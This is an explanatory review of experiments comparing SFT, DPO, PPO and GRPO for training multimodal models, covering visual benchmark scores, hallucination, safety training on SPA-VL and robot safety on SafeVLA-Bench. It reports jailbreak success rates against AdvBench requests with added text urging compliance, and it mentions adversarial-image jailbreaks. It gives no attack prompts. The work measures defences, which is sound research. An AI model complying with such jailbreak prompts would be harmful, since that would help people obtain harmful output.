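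In a fair comparison, researchers train copies of one model in different ways on the same images and questions, then give every copy the same tests. The training signals still differ, because SFT learns from one answer per question, DPO from two, and reinforcement learning from rewards.

### SFT and DPO on the same questions

In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) built models from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 vision encoders, and first trained each one on 3.2 million ordinary examples. They then trained two copies on the same 20,000 image-question items from the MPO data, one with SFT on the preferred answers and the other with DPO on both the preferred and rejected answers. The "RL" in the title mostly refers to DPO, which they class as reinforcement learning.

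DPO had the better average over 16 tests for all seven combinations of language model and encoder, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. With the 3B language model and the L/16 encoder, it led by 4.2 points on reading text and charts, 2.4 on tasks that depend on close visual inspection, and about 0.3 on knowledge questions.

ChartQA alone accounts for most of DPO's 4.2-point lead. DPO scored 65.4 on it and SFT 55.1, while DPO's lead on the other three text and chart tests averaged only 2.2 points. SFT's ChartQA scores are also odd, because with the larger So/16 encoder, the 3B model scored 58.5 after SFT and the 1.5B model scored 62.1. A larger language model should not be worse at reading charts, so the low score probably has a cause other than poor vision.

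The style of the training answers is a likely cause. Some answers in the MPO data contain long reasoning with special markers, while most of the earlier training data had short answers. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20,000 items with shorter preferred answers, to see whether the original data had favored DPO. These are DPO's leads over SFT in points for the 3B model with the So/16 encoder:

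| Preferred answers in training | ChartQA | All text and chart tests | Vision-centered tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | +9.1 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Under 60 words, no reasoning markers | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| Under 30 words | −0.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 | −0.8 |

Without the reasoning answers, DPO's lead over SFT on ChartQA almost disappeared, mostly because SFT's score rose by 6.1 points, while DPO's fell by 2.7. Song and colleagues suggest that short answers also leave less difference between the preferred and rejected answer for DPO to learn from, which would explain its drop. On vision-centered tests, DPO's lead stayed above 2 points for this model but shrank from 2.9 to 1.3 points for the 1.5B model.

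SFT reinforces the length and format of the preferred answer along with its content, while in DPO any format that the preferred and rejected answers share largely cancels out. In another experiment, Song and colleagues raised the share of training items whose answers exceeded 100 words or contained reasoning markers from 0% to 80%. SFT's average score fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's stayed stable. They take this to mean that DPO copes better with a new kind of data. This advantage lies more in retaining existing abilities than in learning new ones.

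### Can 3,000 preference pairs beat 40,000 answers?

A 1.5B model averaged 60.4 when trained with DPO on 3,000 items and 59.5 when trained with SFT on 40,000. The model seems to learn far more from each example with DPO.

The scores at other data sizes suggest that DPO's advantage may come partly from doing less damage to the model. Between 3,000 and 40,000 items, DPO gained only 0.9 points, while SFT climbed from 56.4 to 59.5. On one test of depth and distance in images, SFT scored 41.7 after 3,000 items and 59.1 after 40,000. SFT may have damaged the model at first and then gradually repaired it. DPO on 3,000 items may have left the model mostly unchanged, since one pass in batches of 256 amounts to only 12 updates, and DPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's. The comparison tables omit the model's scores from before this stage, so it isn't possible to tell how much of DPO's advantage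 is improvement and how much is less damage.

DPO also uses more text per item than SFT, because each item includes a rejected answer as well as a preferred one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of supervision is therefore not perfectly matched. Given the 3,000-item result, the extra text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but that result can't be used to separate the value of the rejected answers from the effect of the smaller changes DPO makes. Song and colleagues suggest extending SFT to use the rejected answers too.

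With all other settings fixed, DPO's average peaked at 61.4 with 60,000 preference items and fell to 54.7 with 150,000. A lower learning rate might have prevented the drop, but a team that used 150,000 items for both methods without adjusting the settings could have judged DPO much less favorably.

### A test of the vision encoder itself

Unlike LLaVA's original training, this experiment also updated the vision encoder. Song and colleagues could therefore detach the encoder, freeze it, connect it to a new language model and train the combined model on other data. This test isolates vision better because the old language model's style can't carry over.

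The average was 52.4 with the original So/16 encoder, 54.6 with the encoder from the SFT model, and 55.6 with the encoder from the DPO model. DPO therefore kept an advantage of about one point, and two other encoders gave similar results. The larger gain, 2.2 points, came from training the encoder together with a language model.

The researchers also reused the first layer of the old projector, so the gain may not come from the encoder alone. One variant, with an entirely new projector, is listed with the same average as the original encoder, 52.4. Their four category scores are also the same, but in a different order, so this is probably a labelling mistake. If the listing is correct, the improvement depends on the reused projector layer.

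Two other measurements bear on alignment more directly. On HallusionBench, the 1.5B model answered 48.8% of questions correctly after DPO and 40.8% after SFT. On POPE, its F1 scores were nearly equal at 86.6 and 86.5. After DPO, its yes answers were more often correct, but it missed slightly more of the objects that were present. This agrees with the research on DPO variants, in which preference training tended to make models more cautious.

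The text-only results were more lopsided. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 1.5B model scored 46.8 after DPO and 34.7 after SFT, while two other text tests showed little difference. Song and colleagues suspect that the training data overlap with MMLU's subjects. But both copies of the model were trained on the same questions, so overlap alone can't explain the gap. A loss of language ability during SFT would fit the other results better.

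### PPO, GRPO and mixed training

Song and colleagues also compared SFT with other preference and reinforcement learning methods:

| Starting model | SFT | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.8 | GRPO: 65.9 | +3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.0-7B | 33.1 | PPO: 34.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with L/16 encoder | 59.4 | DPO: 61.0 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with L/16 encoder | 59.4 | MPO: 61.5 | +2.1 |

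The GRPO comparison trained both methods for 1,500 steps, but GRPO also needed computation to sample answers. The code was designed for marking objects with boxes, a task where a program can check the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was already a capable released model, so GRPO's 3.1-point lead over SFT could again be partly because GRPO damaged the model less.

The PPO result is weaker evidence because Song and colleagues used the released LLaVA-RLHF model for PPO but trained a LLaVA model themselves for SFT. PPO also used a 13B reward model and the human comparisons it was trained on. They point out this problem and chose DPO for the main comparison partly to avoid it.

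MPO, which here combines DPO with an SFT loss and a loss that classifies answers as good or bad, scored half a point higher than DPO alone. This difference is too small to rank the two methods on a single model, but the added SFT loss does no obvious harm when used with a preference loss.

### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

The most closely matched safety comparison is between DPO and PPO. In *SPA-VL* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same preference pairs. The full training set has about 93,000 pairs for 32,000 images, with answers from 12 models. GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness, so both methods learned from AI feedback. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where its choice changed.

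Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 20.5% of the MM-SafetyBench items and to 99.8% of the typed AdvBench requests with added text urging it to agree. The last two columns show helpfulness, measured as the share of comparisons with GPT-4V that the trained model won on HelpEval, the researchers' own test, counting only questions both models answered safely.

| Pairs | MM-SafetyBench, DPO | MM-SafetyBench, PPO | AdvBench with added text, DPO | AdvBench with added text, PPO | HelpEval wins, DPO | HelpEval wins, PPO |
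|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| 5,000 | 4.5% | 10.3% | 40.0% | 85.8% | 42.9% | 48.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 40.9% | 67.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 45.7% | 52.1% |
| 90,000 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.6% | 71.0% |

DPO needed fewer pairs than PPO to stop most harmful answers. From 30,000 pairs on, both methods produce harmful answers at rates too close to zero to tell the methods apart on MM-SafetyBench. The percentages imply 672 test items, so the rates in the last row correspond to 10 harmful answers with DPO and 3 with PPO.

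PPO did much better on a helpfulness test with 265 questions, where GPT-4V was both the opponent and the judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a separate reward model is better at balancing several goals. On a second test, with 100 text-only requests, both methods scored 70.0 after training on 90,000 pairs, so the evidence that PPO is more helpful comes mainly from the first test.

Both methods lowered the score on POPE, a hallucination test, which is a side effect the safety tests don't measure. With 90,000 pairs, the score fell from 85.9 to 80.3 with DPO and to 82.1 with PPO. The paper describes the overall loss of general ability as not significant, and most other scores did change little, but a drop of almost 6 points on POPE deserves more attention. DPO also lost more than PPO on three tests of ordinary questions about images.

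The ranking depends on which parameters are trained. When the researchers trained only small add-on matrices on 30,000 pairs, which takes less compute than training the whole language model, DPO still stopped all the AdvBench requests with added text. With PPO, 85.0% of those requests succeeded, compared with 3.3% when the whole language model was trained. On MM-SafetyBench, however, PPO did slightly better with add-on matrices (8.5%) than with full training (9.8%).

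The choice of answers also mattered more than the choice of algorithm. After DPO on about 10,000 pairs, 65.4% of the AdvBench attacks with added text succeeded when the answers came from only the three safest models, compared with 6.5% when they came from all 12. Zhang and colleagues explain that pairs of safe answers contain too few examples of what to avoid. Switching from DPO to PPO at the same data size changed the success rate by only 11 percentage points.

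Results from the other experiments on a shared model were mixed. PPO also beat DPO in Hu and colleagues' VLSBench experiment, but in Zou and colleagues' experiment it did so for only two of the three model sizes tested. There is some evidence that PPO works better than DPO, but it is much less consistent than the evidence that DPO works better than SFT on visual tasks.

### How much a single run can mislead

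Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same data and settings give different models. Researchers can fix these choices with a number called a seed and repeat the training with several seeds to measure the variation.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares alignment strategies on a robot model called $\pi_{0.5}$. Such models take images and instructions but produce movements instead of text. In the benchmark's simulations, an episode counts as safe if the robot breaks none of the rules that apply to its task. For example, it may not press on furniture with more than 200 newtons or tilt a held object by more than 15 degrees. The benchmark measures task completion separately. Fifteen robot models with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their episodes.

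Fan and colleagues ran DPO using the safety labels from one group of tasks. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three seeds. The benchmark normally has 200 episodes per model in each group of tasks. If 85% of 200 episodes are safe, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 89%, so random variation between episodes can alone account for several percentage points.

Variation between training runs comes on top of this. If $\sigma$ is the typical deviation between runs, $p$ the share of safe episodes, $n$ the number of episodes per run and $k$ the number of runs, the standard error of the average is roughly

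$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 3 points, a made-up but plausible value, and $p$ is 90%. With 200 episodes, the standard error is 3.7 points for one run and 2.1 for three. If the true result of the DPO training is 90.8%, a single run could easily score 87% or 94%, so one team would report a gain of 2 points and another a gain of 9 from the same method. Testing on more episodes reduces only the second term, so even with unlimited episodes, a single run would still be off by about 3 points on average.

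The helpfulness results in *SPA-VL* may be an example. PPO's share of wins fell from 67.6% with 10,000 pairs to 52.1% with 30,000, then rose to 71.0% with 90,000. The test has up to 265 questions, so chance in the test should usually change the result by only about 3 points, and there is no obvious reason why more data would make the model less helpful. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. If so, PPO's 20-point lead over DPO at 90,000 pairs is also less certain than it looks.

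Song and colleagues list one score for each model in their main comparison, but DPO won in all seven combinations they tested. If the methods were equally good and the results independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time. The results are not fully independent, because the combinations share training data and tests. Still, DPO's modest but consistent lead is better evidence than a large lead on a single model would be.

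### Comparisons that are still missing

These experiments cover SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning fairly well, but they leave out several comparisons that a team choosing a strategy would need:

- **SFT on the same safety data.** The results in *SPA-VL* include DPO and PPO, but no model trained with SFT on the preferred answers. That run would show whether the rejected answers are worth collecting for safety, and it would be the cheapest of the three.
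- **Human and AI labels for the same answers.** In the comparison by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, the answers came from different models as well as the labels from different sources. A direct test would have people and an AI judge label identical pairs, then train with DPO on each set.
- **Adversarial training and safety fine-tuning against the same attack.** Malik and colleagues tested jailbreaks with manipulated images on models with different encoders. The missing comparison is with a model that has an ordinary encoder but has learned refusals from a dataset such as VLGuard.
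- **All four faults on one set of models.** Song and colleagues measured visual ability and hallucination, but not harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues measured harmful answers, helpfulness and POPE, but not resistance to images with optimized pixel changes. A strategy can look best in either study while making an unmeasured fault worse.
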